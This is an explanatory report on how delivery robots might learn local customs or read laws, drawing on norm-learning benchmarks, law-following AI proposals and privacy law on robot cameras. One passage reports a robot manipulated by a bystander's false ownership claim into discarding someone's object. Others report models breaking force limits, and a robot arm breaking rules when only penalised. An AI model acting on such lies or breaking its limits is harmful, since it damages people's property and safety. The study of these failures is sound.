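*NormGym*, published in November 2026, tests whether general-purpose AI models can learn norms from a community. The model controls a newcomer in a simulated café, post office or similar place, where people follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as keeping out of a marked zone. Anyone who breaks it gets a visible red cross. After 200 steps, the researchers stop the model from updating its belief about the norm and give it new tasks in which the shortest route always breaks the norm.

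The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed its task without a violation 55.3% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its difficulty was in discovering it. People reached 88%, which overstates typical human performance because it counts only the best result among the roughly four people who tried each of 25 norms.

The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from seeing others penalised, and almost nothing from watching people comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that the norm was to stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. It kept this rule while other people broke it 173 times without penalty, and dropped it only after getting a red cross itself. This is a bad way to learn about trespass, because the robot has to enter someone's garden first and somebody has to be at home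 to object.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests models with 1,853 questions about first-person videos of real scenes. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, so keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. Models choose the most appropriate next action from five options, along with the best reason for it. Some questions concern privacy, which includes respecting people's possessions and staying out of private spaces. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both answers right 53.7% of the time, while people scored 92.4%. Over 70% of model errors came from poor reasoning about norms, and under 25% from misperceiving the scene.

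The gap between models and people is probably smaller than those scores suggest. In *NoRA*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that people often disagreed with EgoNormia's official answers, partly because some of those answers neglected immediate safety. Several actions can also be reasonable in the same scene. When NoRA's own annotators worked separately on the same clips, their agreement was 0.81 on the possible actions but only 0.61 on which one to take.

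*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a different weakness. It added an option describing an action visible in the video to EgoNormia questions. Models chose this option far more often than they chose an unrelated action in the same position, and their accuracy fell. A delivery robot with this weakness might follow a resident into her house because it saw her walk in.

Models do much better when someone asks them directly about a norm than when they have to recognize for themselves that it applies. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, found that GPT-4o correctly judged 98.75% of written cases and 92.5% of pictured ones across five norms. Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, asked three newer models to plan ordinary jobs in simulated homes and streets without mentioning the norm that applied. The models achieved the goal 67.4%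 of the time but followed the norm only 24.7% of the time. When the instructions stated the norm, the models followed it 63.8% of the time.

A reminder made models more likely to follow the rules on rooms and belongings. Models asked to find a friend's ball stayed out of someone else's bedroom in 0.7% of runs without a reminder and 71.3% with one. The figures for leaving other people's belongings alone were 56% and 100%. The bedroom test is strict, though, because many people would take the friend's request as implied permission to look in any room with an open door.

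| Test | Models without the rule | Models told the rule | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoNormia, action and reason | 53.7% | – | 92.4% |
| NormAct, all norms | 24.7% | 63.8% | – |
| NormAct, private rooms | 0.7% | 71.3% | – |
| NormGym, all norms | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |
| NormGym, norms on where to go | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |

(The EgoNormia figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the NormAct figures average three models, and the NormGym figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol.)

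There is less evidence about real pavements. According to *Probing Prompt Design for Socially Compliant Robot Navigation with Vision Language Models* (2026), robots that learn to move among people from demonstrations or simulations tend to do poorly in new situations, because the training rarely captures the subtler interactions. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a review, notes that few tests take place in the real world. In one real-world test, people say whether the robot behaved as they would expect, which is closer to what a city would want to know than a count of collisions.

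### Bad teachers and false claims

A robot that learns from people can also learn their bad habits. If everyone on a street takes a short cut across the same garden, a robot that learns by watching will conclude that anyone may cross it. If neighbours shout at it whenever it delivers to an immigrant family, it may learn to avoid the house. A robot can also pick up stereotypes from background information. Before asking anyone, Hashimoto's system strongly favoured Bob, the office worker, as the laptop's owner. That was a sensible guess in this family, but the same reasoning would be wrong in a home where the laptop belongs to a homemaker who writes novels at night.

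Bad norms can also last. When Oldenburg and Tan started a group of agents with no norms and let them learn from one another, many of the norms that emerged served no purpose. The agents' built-in motive to comply probably helped sustain those norms, and it could preserve harmful ones too. A fleet of robots that copied each other might also invent its own customs.

If coded law ranked above anything the robot learns, so that custom could only add restrictions, a private garden would stay closed to the robot however many people walked across it. But custom also makes it lawful to walk up a stranger's front path, so the code would have to specify which customs can grant permission.

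Tan's method offers another check, because people can read its rules, and each rule can use only terms that designers have supplied. An operator could leave out any term for race or religion and inspect the rules before a fleet uses them. This would not catch every biased rule, since a rule about a particular area can still exclude people of one race or religion, but the bias would be easier to find than in a neural network.

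Bystanders can also lie, and Tan's demonstration shows how easily a lie could work. The robot had learned not to throw away one user's object, so it refused when a second user told it to. When the second user claimed to be the sole owner, the robot threw the object away.

A better system would treat what people tell it as evidence that may be false. In the earlier example with one rule, suppose people wrongly stop the robot in 10% of cases where nobody owns the box. After a reprimand, the probability of ownership is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or about 0.81 instead of 1. The system would also accept "stop" more readily than "go ahead", because wrongly going ahead can destroy someone's property, while wrongly stopping delays a job. But anyone could then keep robots off a public path by telling them to stop.

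### Customs toward robots

Robots can also learn only the customs that people already have, and people have not had long to develop customs for robots. Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson (2023), in *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law*, argue that norms between people and robots are not yet well established. They cite a study in which people found a robot more trustworthy when it approached quickly, but found a person more trustworthy when the person approached slowly. People also did more to correct the situation, such as stepping back, when a robot came too close than when a person did.

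A robot that copied polite pedestrians could still frighten people. Zhu and colleagues imagine one that quietly keeps a considerate distance behind someone walking home alone at night, and scares them because it is following them. Attitudes also vary between groups and with how familiar people are with robots. One study that Zhu and colleagues cite found women less receptive than men to the idea of police robots on patrol. So the norms a robot learns on a university campus may not suit the neighbourhood next to it.

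Supporters of learning can reply that robots should learn from how people react to robots, not from how people treat each other. Corrections like those Tan used already show such reactions, because the person is speaking to the robot. Zhu's team recommends looking for robot behaviours that people react to consistently, and recording how attitudes differ between groups, particularly marginalised ones. Reactions will probably change as robots become more familiar, so a robot should give less weight to older corrections.

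### The first day in a new town

A newly arrived robot has no local corrections to learn from, and its early mistakes affect people who never agreed to teach it. Oldenburg and Tan suggest starting with a language model's general knowledge to estimate which norms are likely. Robots in a fleet can also share what they learn. NormGym gives this idea some support, because Claude Opus 5's success rate fell only from 55.3% to 51.3% when it had to apply a norm in an unfamiliar layout. But the norm stayed the same in that test, and customs may differ between towns.

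The evidence on general knowledge is mixed. Rezaei and colleagues improved performance by 10% on new EgoNormia clips by retrieving relevant examples from the rest of the collection. Zhao and colleagues found that a bank of more than 150,000 general norms raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. A plain description of the relevant objects and people in the scene raised it to 67.1%, so the main difficulty was identifying what mattered.

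When somebody knows the rule, telling the robot is more reliable than having it learn. A householder can say "use the side gate" in less time than it takes to correct a robot that has gone through the flower bed. Learning is more useful for norms that nobody thinks to mention until a robot breaks them.

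## The case for models that read the law

Councils and legislatures already publish many local rules. A general AI model, like those behind chatbots, could look up the rules for the robot's location and reason from them. The same software would then work in Karlsruhe and New York, without anyone having to translate each by-law into code or wait for a robot to break it. When a council changed a rule, the robot would only need the new text.

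Until recently, robots could not interpret laws written in plain English. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) recall why roboticists in 2009 thought they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws into real robots: "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Language models can now compare a rule in plain English with a description of a scene. It is still uncertain how often they find the right rule and read it correctly.

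### Loyal within the law

Reading the law is only useful if the robot then obeys it, even when its operator would gain by ignoring it. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build AI agents to obey the law in this way, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. An agent would be loyal to its principal, the person or organisation it works for, but would refuse illegal orders. It would have to comply rigorously with a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

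The best argument for models that read the law applies where punishment comes too late or not at all. The usual way to control a machine is to hold its owner liable for the harm it does. That works poorly in government, where immunity often protects officials and the state. A human official may also refuse an unlawful order, and a government that replaced its staff with obedient software would lose that check. An agent that refused unlawful orders would preserve the check and prevent harm without anyone having to win a lawsuit afterwards.

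Delivery companies have no such immunity, but liability can be a weak deterrent for them too. Few people would sue over one robot crossing their lawn. The robot arm that Waldner and colleagues tested often broke the rules when breaking them only incurred a penalty.

O'Keefe and colleagues also hold that law is a more legitimate standard for AI than a set of values. With pavement robots, for example, residents can vote out the council that wrote a by-law but not the engineers who decided what counts as considerate robot behaviour.

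The proposal would place legal duties on the agents themselves. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as the proposal's central innovation, because an agent could bear duties without gaining the full rights of a legal person. Pavement robots don't need these duties, because their operators are already legally responsible for them and a company can build a robot that obeys by-laws without anyone deciding that the robot owes a duty.

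A reader of *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier online post by O'Keefe, objected in the discussion that the law adds little, because an AI that follows human preferences will already comply with any law that is obviously a good idea in all circumstances. O'Keefe replied that he had never meant AI should follow all laws, which would be hard and unnecessary, but that the set worth following was unlikely to be trivial. On property, O'Keefe's position seems stronger than the reader's, because people's preferences conflict. A customer may want the robot to cut across a neighbour's grass when the neighbour doesn't, and the law determines whose preference counts.

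His reply still requires someone to choose which laws to include. Core criminal law would leave out most of the rules that matter to a pavement robot, such as a city's limits on its speed, its size and where it can go. But if every ordinance were included, the robot would have to follow small rules that people often break for good reasons. For example, a courier might step onto a verge to let someone in a wheelchair past, and a robot that refused to do the same would block the pavement. The law may well excuse the courier, but a robot would have to find that excuse as well as the rule.

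The proposal also assumes more ability than O'Keefe's team attributed to the models of 2025, which they said could read law only "with some reliability". They were writing about future agents that match human experts at computer work. Specialists have not settled the matter. More than forty scholars discussed the idea at a workshop in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their discussions without trying to state a consensus.

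### A driving plan and a local handbook

An early test of the mechanism used cars. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) built LLaDA, a system that rewrites a driving plan to suit local traffic rules. Its inputs, all text, are the plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected, and the local driver's handbook. In the paper's example, a driver used to California is about to turn right at a red light in New York City when somebody honks.

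1. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, picks one or two keywords from the plan and the unexpected event.
2. The software pulls out every handbook paragraph that contains those keywords.
3. GPT-4 reads the paragraphs alongside the plan and writes a new plan, which in this case is to wait, because New York City generally forbids turning right on red.
4. In a self-driving car, a separate planner then uses the new instructions to redraw the car's path.

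Li's team showed 24 people eight of LLaDA's instructions, each beside the relevant law. People judged that the instruction strictly followed the law in 70.3% of responses and found it very or extremely helpful in 82.8%. So in at least one response in eight, someone found an instruction very or extremely helpful without agreeing that it strictly followed the law.

The test on driving data was more demanding but showed little. The researchers trained a planner on trips in Singapore, where people drive on the left, and tested it on trips in Boston. With LLaDA's guidance, the planner's average distance from the path a human driver took fell from 0.63 to 0.62 metres, and its collision rate fell from 0.58% to 0.56%. Neither measure shows whether the car obeyed Massachusetts law. In a separate safety check, LLaDA gave no dangerous advice in 200 examples, but these involved stop signs, red lights,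 heavy rain and pedestrians, where the right response is much the same everywhere.

In one published example, LLaDA gives a plausible answer that misses the local rule. An emergency vehicle approaches from behind on a German motorway, and LLaDA tells the driver to move to the right. The LLaDA paper presents this as an adaptation, although it also describes pulling over to the right as what Americans do. In slow or stationary traffic, German law requires drivers in the left-hand lane to move left and everyone else to move right, which opens a corridor between them. A driver in the left-hand lane who followed LLaDA's advice would move into the emergency vehicle's path.

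LLaDA's keyword search is now dated. Current search agents write their own queries and read several pages before answering. Google DeepMind's newest reasoning model for robots accepts up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, enough for a long by-law as well as camera images. Li's team listed other weaknesses that a bigger model does not necessarily fix. The system was too slow to run continuously in a moving car, and it depended on an accurate description of the scene. It also corrected a plan only when a driver noticed something odd and asked. A robot on its own has to recognize that a rule might apply before it will look for one, and the models that Zhao and colleagues tested often failed to do this with ordinary norms.

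### Constitutions for robots

Sermanet's team at Google DeepMind also gave robots rules in plain language, but had AI models write them. The team calls these rules a robot constitution. The software puts the constitution at the start of the model's prompt and has the model judge whether a given instruction would violate it.

The process begins with a photograph of a home or office, often from a robot's camera. One model suggests a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator adds it to the photograph. The first model then writes instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, along with rules that would prevent the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another step filters thousands of these rules, removing any that repeat or conflict with rules already on the list.

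In another process, a model generates a case in which a rule gives a bad result, amends the rule to cover it, and repeats this until it runs out of cases. Asimov's ban on injuring a human, for example, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended version requires it to minimise harm. Amendments like these raised one constitution's agreement with human judgments from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result was 84.3%, on the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given scene.

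These constitutions do not vary by place. Sermanet and colleagues decline to recommend a universal constitution, because rules have to fit different legal, cultural and administrative contexts. They expect users to add and remove rules for their own sites. But their robot rules came from imagined accidents in homes and offices, not from any city's law. One rule reads "I should respect the privacy and property of others", which does not help a robot decide whether a chair on the kerb in Karlsruhe belongs to anyone. The amending process also tends to make rules more general, but by-laws are useful to a robot because they are specific.

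Later versions of the benchmark test physical safety in more depth. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and questions about a particular robot's physical limits, such as how much force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), every leading model in that study, including GPT-5, broke such limits at least 30% of the time when it had to combine them with physics and images. In July 2026 Google DeepMind added ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure.

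Parada's announcement mentions no test of local law. *ARC*, which promotes its own certification scheme, similarly complains that the benchmark does not address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the official description of the reasoning model, tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including transportation and other areas where a malfunction could foreseeably damage property. Read broadly, that warning would exclude many delivery robots.

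### The same question in fifty states

Unemployment insurance law has nothing to do with robots, but it provides good evidence of how well models read law across many places, because every US state has to answer the same questions in its own words. Half a dozen or so lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months comparing the state laws and publish the results in 200 pages of tables. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, converted the tables into LaborBench, a set of 3,700 questions, and used it to test five language models equipped with a search tool for state law.

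The best model, a version of Google's Gemini, was right 68% of the time. One of its mistakes was about who counts as an employer. Colorado and the federal government both include anyone who had a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini's answer put Colorado's threshold at 20 days and the federal one at 20 weeks, which made two laws with nearly the same wording look different. A robot that made this kind of mistake would change its behaviour when it crossed a border, even though the rule was the same on both sides.

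Those were small or inexpensive models even in 2025. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used LaborBench again to test three specialised legal tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions. The commercial products did badly. Westlaw AI got 58% right and Lexis+ AI 64%, when answering "yes" to everything would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI was also inconsistent, changing 12 of 24 answers when asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

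The third tool, STARA, which some of the same researchers had helped to build, got 83%. Unlike a keyword search, it keeps each provision together with the definitions and cross-references that affect its meaning, and a language model then decides whether the provision answers the question. When Afane's team checked the 181 cases in which STARA had apparently found a law that didn't exist, they found that it was right in 135 of them and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. Counting those as correct raises its accuracy to 92%. That figure is slightly too high, because the team reviewed only the cases where STARA and the lawyers disagreed and so didn't correct any mistakes they shared. The commercial tools did not get the same full review, so 83% is the fairer number to compare with theirs.

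Some of STARA's remaining errors would also be a problem for a robot. It cited a Michigan formula that applies only to benefit years before October 2000, because the old rule is still in the state's code. It missed rules in Utah, Oregon and Nevada because they were in regulations or policy documents, and STARA searched only statutes. A city's rules for pavement robots may likewise be in permit conditions, which a search of the city code would miss.

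### Local rules and the wrong place

General-purpose agents tend to answer questions about local government less accurately than questions about state or federal government. *CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 4,097 questions from government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia. The models could search the web and had to pick exactly the right answers from eight options. Their average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on local questions than on federal ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did 22.5 points worse.

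| Test | Who or what answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LaborBench, 2025 | Best general model | 68% |
| LaborBench, 2026 | Westlaw AI | 58% |
| LaborBench, 2026 | Lexis+ AI | 64% |
| LaborBench, 2026 | STARA | 83% (92% after corrections) |
| CIVI, all questions | Best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.3% |
| CIVI, local questions | Average of ten models | 56.7% |
| CIVI, sample of 150 questions | Five people with a search engine | 92.7% |

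(The tests use different kinds of question, so scores are comparable only within each one.)

Developers have since released stronger models, and scores have probably risen. Liu and colleagues traced 72.1% of the failures they found to retrieval, meaning the model did not search or did not find the right page. Gemini 3 Flash searched for only 13.5% of the questions. If supplying the right page had fixed all the retrieval failures, the ten models' average score would have risen from about 61% to about 89%. A city could therefore help robots a great deal by keeping its current rules at one stable web address, without writing any code.

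A model can also apply a rule in the wrong place. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. For example, a 16-year-old who buys an online membership may be able to cancel the contract in California, while in Germany the contract may need a legal representative's approval. Models could often choose the correct set of outcomes but failed to match each outcome to its jurisdiction, and they had particular trouble citing the right legal source. Without that source, a robot's answer would be hard to check even if it were correct.

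*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that chatbots infer a user's jurisdiction partly from the language of the question, and can give a fluent, plausible answer about the wrong one. Robots have an advantage because their coordinates are available. An operator should pass the city, county and state to the model as facts, so that a householder in Texas who speaks to a robot in Spanish doesn't get the law of Mexico.

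### What Indiana's drone law forbids

A model can read its source correctly and still get the law wrong if the source is wrong. Indiana's House Bill 1249, a 2026 law on various criminal matters, is an example. Suppose a delivery drone's planned route crosses a poultry farm at 200 feet, and the farmer has not agreed to it.

A news search might lead the model to *Indiana law targets unauthorized drones amid farm safety concerns*, Baumgarth's report for the state's public broadcaster. Baumgarth writes that the bill makes it a Class A misdemeanour to fly an unauthorised drone over someone else's property without consent. A robot that took this as its rule would not fly over any property in Indiana until the owner agreed, so it would refuse the flight and most others.

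The Indiana Office of Court Services' *Various criminal law matters* (2026) is more careful, stating only that "certain uses of a drone constitute remote aerial harassment". This is accurate but does not identify the uses, so the robot would have to look for them elsewhere.

The text that both houses passed is in Indiana General Assembly's *HEA 1249* (2026). Section 44 sets out four ways to commit remote aerial harassment:

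- flying a drone in a manner intended to harass another person;
- flying over another person's property without consent, with the intent to harass, disturb or injure a person or animal there, or to damage or disturb a crop;
- knowingly or intentionally dispersing a substance from a drone onto another person's property without consent;
- flying over another person's property without consent, at least recklessly, in a manner that interferes with or endangers another aircraft.

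There are defences for mechanical or electronic failure, for avoiding a greater harm, and for unintentional overspray onto neighbouring land if the pilot took reasonable precautions.

The news report leaves out that the offence requires intent. A company that only wants to deliver a parcel does not mean to disturb the farmer's chickens, so the flight would not normally be this offence. This would be less clear if the company kept using the route after the farmer had shown that the birds panicked each time, although knowing that a flight will disturb animals is not quite the same as intending it to. The robot should conclude from the Act only that the flight is probably not remote aerial harassment, since the farmer might still have a civil claim for trespass.

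| Source | Rule a robot would take from it | Crossing the farm without consent |
|---|---|---|
| News report | No flight over property without the owner's consent | A crime |
| Courts' summary | Some uses of a drone are harassment | No answer |
| Enrolled Act | No flight without consent that is meant to harass, disturb or damage, or that endangers aircraft; no spraying without consent | Not this offence, without such intent or danger |

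Telling the model to trust only government pages would not solve the problem. A list of new laws that the State of Indiana (2026) prepared for police officers includes the intent to harass or disturb, but it shortens the spraying offence to "knowingly or intentionally disperses any substance". Read literally, that would prohibit a farmer from spraying her own field by drone. The list also describes the aircraft offence as requiring intent to interfere or endanger, although recklessness is enough under the Act. A news article, the Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Rural Hoosiers lean on the law to fight drones*, was as accurate as the official list about intent to disturb animals or damage crops.

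A robot may also mistake failed bills, outdated descriptions or laws not yet in force for current law. A draft of House Bill 1064, which the Indiana General Assembly (2026) considered in the same session, would have made it a nuisance to fly repeatedly over private land without the owner's permission. The bill failed, but its text closely resembles law, and a search engine could return it as such. A page from the Indiana Office of Court Services (2017) describes the Act that first created the crime of remote aerial harassment, before the legislature added provisions on crops, animals and spraying. The governor signed the new version in March 2026, but it took effect only on 1 July, so a robot that read it in April and applied it immediately would have done so too early.

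An operator can prevent many of these errors by having the model read the law before the robot sets out. STARA takes about four minutes to answer one question for one state, which is far too slow for a robot waiting at a garden gate but easily fast enough for a company preparing to open in Indianapolis. The model can quote the section it relied on and give that section's effective date, and a lawyer can check both against the official code. The robot then stores the approved rule, and the company repeats the search whenever the legislature or the council has met.

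## Whether robots can comply with rules on recording

Robots can follow rules on entry fairly easily, because a robot that may not cross a lawn can go round it. Rules on recording are harder to follow because a robot has to sense its surroundings to move. A delivery robot that turned its cameras away from everyone who had not agreed to be filmed would risk running into them.

Designers can reduce the conflict a little by using laser scanners and low-resolution depth sensors, which show where a person is without showing their face. But many robots need cameras as well, for instance to see the colour of a traffic light, and those cameras also capture faces, number plates and front rooms.

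There are three main proposals for protecting privacy when robots record. Some operators and cities want the robot itself to discard or blur personal images. Much of the industry would rather let robots record what they need and restrict what companies do with the recordings later. Bitkom (2019), Germany's digital industry association, asked European regulators to treat recording, internal use and disclosure as separate stages, partly because a person's objection would have to work differently at each one. Others emphasise notice and consent. *Privacy in the age of robotics*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that anyone who shares a space with an autonomous robot should be able to make informed decisions about their own privacy.

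### Laws against capturing images

Suppose a delivery robot on the pavement passes a house where a family is eating dinner at a lit front window. The cameras it uses for steering have the table in view as well as the pavement.

California's privacy statute mainly regulates the act of recording. As amended by *AB 856* (2015), it makes people liable if they knowingly enter someone's land, or the airspace above it, without permission in order to capture images or sound of private or family activity, in a way that would offend a reasonable person. They are also liable if they stay outside but use a device to try to capture what they could otherwise have got only by trespassing. They may have to pay up to three times the damage they caused and a fine of $5,000 to $50,000. A company that directs someone else to do any of this is also liable.

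The robot's operator is probably safe under this statute. The robot has not entered the property, it is not there to film the family, and anyone walking past could see the same scene. That would change if the operator used a zoom lens to examine the papers on the table, or raised a camera above a hedge. Deleting the images immediately would not help in those cases, because under the statute it is no defence that nothing was captured.

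However, the statute has little effect on footage a company captured lawfully. If the operator kept the dinner footage and later sold it, the family would have to rely on another law.

Texas has a narrower law, which makes it an offence to use a drone to capture an image of a person or private property with intent to conduct surveillance on them. The law does not apply to wheeled robots, because they are not aircraft. It does cover delivery drones, but an operator would commit the offence only if they took images intending to conduct surveillance. There are also at least 21 exceptions, including images taken with consent, from below eight feet, or of people on public property.

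Journalists challenged this law in the same case as the state's limits on low flights, and the federal appeals court ruled against them in October 2023. The court later replaced that opinion with *National Press Photographers Association v. McCraw* (Willett, 2024), which reached the same result. It accepted that the First Amendment gives filming some protection, but held that the Texas law regulates how people take a picture, not what the picture shows, so it applied a moderately demanding test instead of the strictest one. Judge Don Willett noted that someone could lawfully take the same picture from a helicopter or a tall ladder.

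That reasoning helps justify upholding the law, but it also shows how little the law protects the family, since a camera on a pole could record what a drone may not. The ruling also leaves operators unsure what counts as surveillance. The journalists had argued that the law was too vague, but the court did not decide this because none of them faced a credible threat of prosecution. An operator that films only to avoid trees seems safe, but it would be taking a risk if it also kept the video to study who comes and goes.

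### Laws on what happens to the data

Under European law, whether a picture identifies anyone matters more than how it was taken. In the leading case, František Ryneš installed a camera at his house after attackers had repeatedly broken his windows. It covered his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007 the camera recorded an attack with a catapult, and the police used the footage to identify two suspects. One of them complained, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš.

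*The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its judgment, explains that a recorded image of a recognisable person is personal data. The exception for purely personal or household activity did not cover a camera that pointed at a public footpath. But the court added that Ryneš, the camera's owner, could be justified in recording without consent to protect his family and property. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since replaced the 1995 directive that the court applied, but regulators still follow the court's reasoning.

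A delivery company could not use the household exception at all, because it covers only private individuals. A family's own robot might qualify while it works indoors. If it constantly records the street through a window, though, the GDPR applies, according to the EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026). (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's national privacy regulators.)

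To rely on a legitimate interest, as Ryneš could, the delivery company would have to show that the interest is real, that it needs the recording, and that the interests of the people filmed do not outweigh its own. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2019 on processing of personal data through video devices* (2020) discuss a similar case, a dashboard camera that collects evidence in case of an accident. They conclude that the camera must not constantly record traffic and people near the road, because the accident is too hypothetical to justify such a serious interference. The guidelines also note that people do not expect monitoring in living areas or private gardens. On this reasoning, the company would find it hard to justify recording every trip in case something happened, and even harder to justify recording the family's dinner.

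The table applies the two approaches to the robot outside the house.

| What happens | California's privacy statute | EU data protection law |
|---|---|---|
| The robot steers by camera and deletes each image at once | Probably no liability | Applies if the images can identify someone |
| The robot records the whole trip in case of an accident | Probably no liability | Hard to justify |
| The robot zooms in on the dinner table | Possible liability | Very hard to justify |
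| The company sends lawfully recorded video to the police unasked | Not covered | Needs its own justification, usually a reasonable suspicion of a crime |

### Notice from a moving camera

European law generally requires an organisation to tell people that it is filming them. A shop can do this with a sign at the door. The European Data Protection Board recommends placing such signs at eye level, where people will see them before they enter the monitored area. This is harder for a robot, because the area it monitors moves with it.

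A case about ticket inspectors in Stockholm shows how strict this duty is. The inspectors' body cameras recorded continuously but deleted the material after one minute by default, according to PPC Land's *Body cameras require immediate disclosure under GDPR, EU court rules*. The Swedish privacy authority still fined the transport company 16 million kronor, including 4 million for telling passengers too little. The company argued it had collected the data indirectly, which would have allowed it to inform people later.

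The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2025. Its summary of the ruling, *GDPR* (2025), explains that observing someone counts as collecting data directly from that person, even if they do nothing and are unaware of it. The company therefore has to provide certain information immediately, though it may put the most important points on a sign and the rest somewhere easy to reach. One of the court's reasons was that later notice could make hidden surveillance easier, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*. The case did not involve robots, but a robot's camera also observes people directly.

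German authorities have proposed that vehicles with dashboard cameras show the company's name, a camera symbol and a short web address on each side, according to the legal research service DataGuidance. This would also suit delivery robots, which have room for all three. But a robot's camera may record a recognisable face from 20 metres away, where nobody could read a web address, so even a well-marked robot will film some people before informing them.

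Consent is even less practical. The EDPB guidelines require a clear act of agreement from everyone in view, and walking into a marked area is not normally enough. A customer could agree in an app before the robot arrives, but the family at dinner can't, and people on a pavement can't reasonably be expected to cross the road to refuse. Some US states' consent rules for sound raise the same difficulty, though an operator can avoid most of it by switching off the microphone.

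### Deleting and blurring on board

If a robot keeps nothing that identifies anyone, most of these duties become easier to meet or disappear. The EDPB guidelines give the example of a parking camera that the GDPR does not cover because it is built to collect no information about people, such as number plates or details that could identify passers-by. A delivery robot could come close to this with sensors that detect a person's outline and speed but not their face.

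Blurring a normal video image is a weaker protection because the camera has already captured the face, but it still has legal value. Fox Rothschild's *Conducting Video Surveillance* (2019), a law firm's summary of the draft European guidance, reports that blurring counts as erasure if nobody can recover the original. But IAPP warns that people in images may remain identifiable even after the best anonymisation. For example, someone who knows the address could recognise a blurred figure who leaves the same front door at eight every morning.

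Hoboken's pilot shows where on-board limits work well. The city planned to use Daxbot robots in July and August 2026 to survey pavements and kerb ramps for accessibility. NJDOT BPRC, New Jersey's resource centre for walking and cycling, reports that the robots may not store any personal information. Hoboken loses little by imposing this rule, because it wants pictures of cracks and ramps, not of residents. The rule would be harder on delivery companies, which use video to investigate thefts and accidents.

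Passers-by may need that video as well. In October 2025, a delivery robot in nearby Jersey City collided with a cyclist, who suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone. Deleting all its video would have protected the privacy of people on the street but left the cyclist with less evidence.

A reasonable compromise is for the robot to overwrite its video every minute or so and save the last minute only after a collision or an attempted theft. The European guidelines accept that automatic deletion, with access only after an incident, may suit some purposes. The company would still have to give people notice under the Stockholm ruling, but it would have far less footage to misuse.

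### Serve's footage and the Los Angeles police

The best-documented case of a delivery company sharing robot video with the police involves Serve Robotics, which delivers for Uber Eats. In February 2023 two men tried to steal one of its robots in Hollywood. *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, a 404 Media article based on emails obtained through a public records request, reported that a Serve employee sent the police a video in March. In July the company uploaded footage in response to a subpoena. The police arrested both men, who were later convicted.

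404 Media describes the March email as proactive, but Serve told the site that the police had asked for the video before the company deleted it. After the report, the Los Angeles police said they received robot footage only when the robot company was the victim of a crime (Quintana, 2023, *Serve Robotics Gave Footage to LAPD After Attempted "Bot-Napping"*).

It is hard to criticise a company for giving the police a video of someone stealing its robot, and European guidance would probably allow it. The bigger concern is what a company would do if the police asked for everything its robots had filmed in a neighbourhood. Chris Gilliard, a surveillance researcher, told 404 Media that he doubted Serve had a policy for such requests. At the time, Serve's privacy policy let it share information whenever it thought this necessary to protect its property or anyone's safety.

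Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026), last updated on 19 October, is stricter in one place, where Serve promises to give robot recordings to the authorities only in response to valid legal process. But a general section on sharing allows disclosure to protect the company's rights and property or to investigate security issues. If that section covers robot video, Serve could still send footage of an attempted theft without a subpoena. The company should state which provision takes priority.

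### How long companies keep footage

Under Serve's notice, the company may also use the video and audio its robots record for purposes beyond steering, such as training AI, mapping streets and modeling how people move. The notice sets no fixed period for keeping robot data. How long the company keeps it depends on legal claims, regulations and contracts with delivery partners. In 2023 the company told 404 Media that it routinely deleted camera footage, but "routinely" does not specify how often.

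Other companies make more specific promises. Knightscope's *Privacy Policy* limits storage of raw video on its security robots to 30 days. Under its *Humanoid Robot Demonstration Privacy Notice*, the software company Cognite configures its demonstration robots by default not to keep information that identifies people, although the notice allows for cases where the company must retain data.

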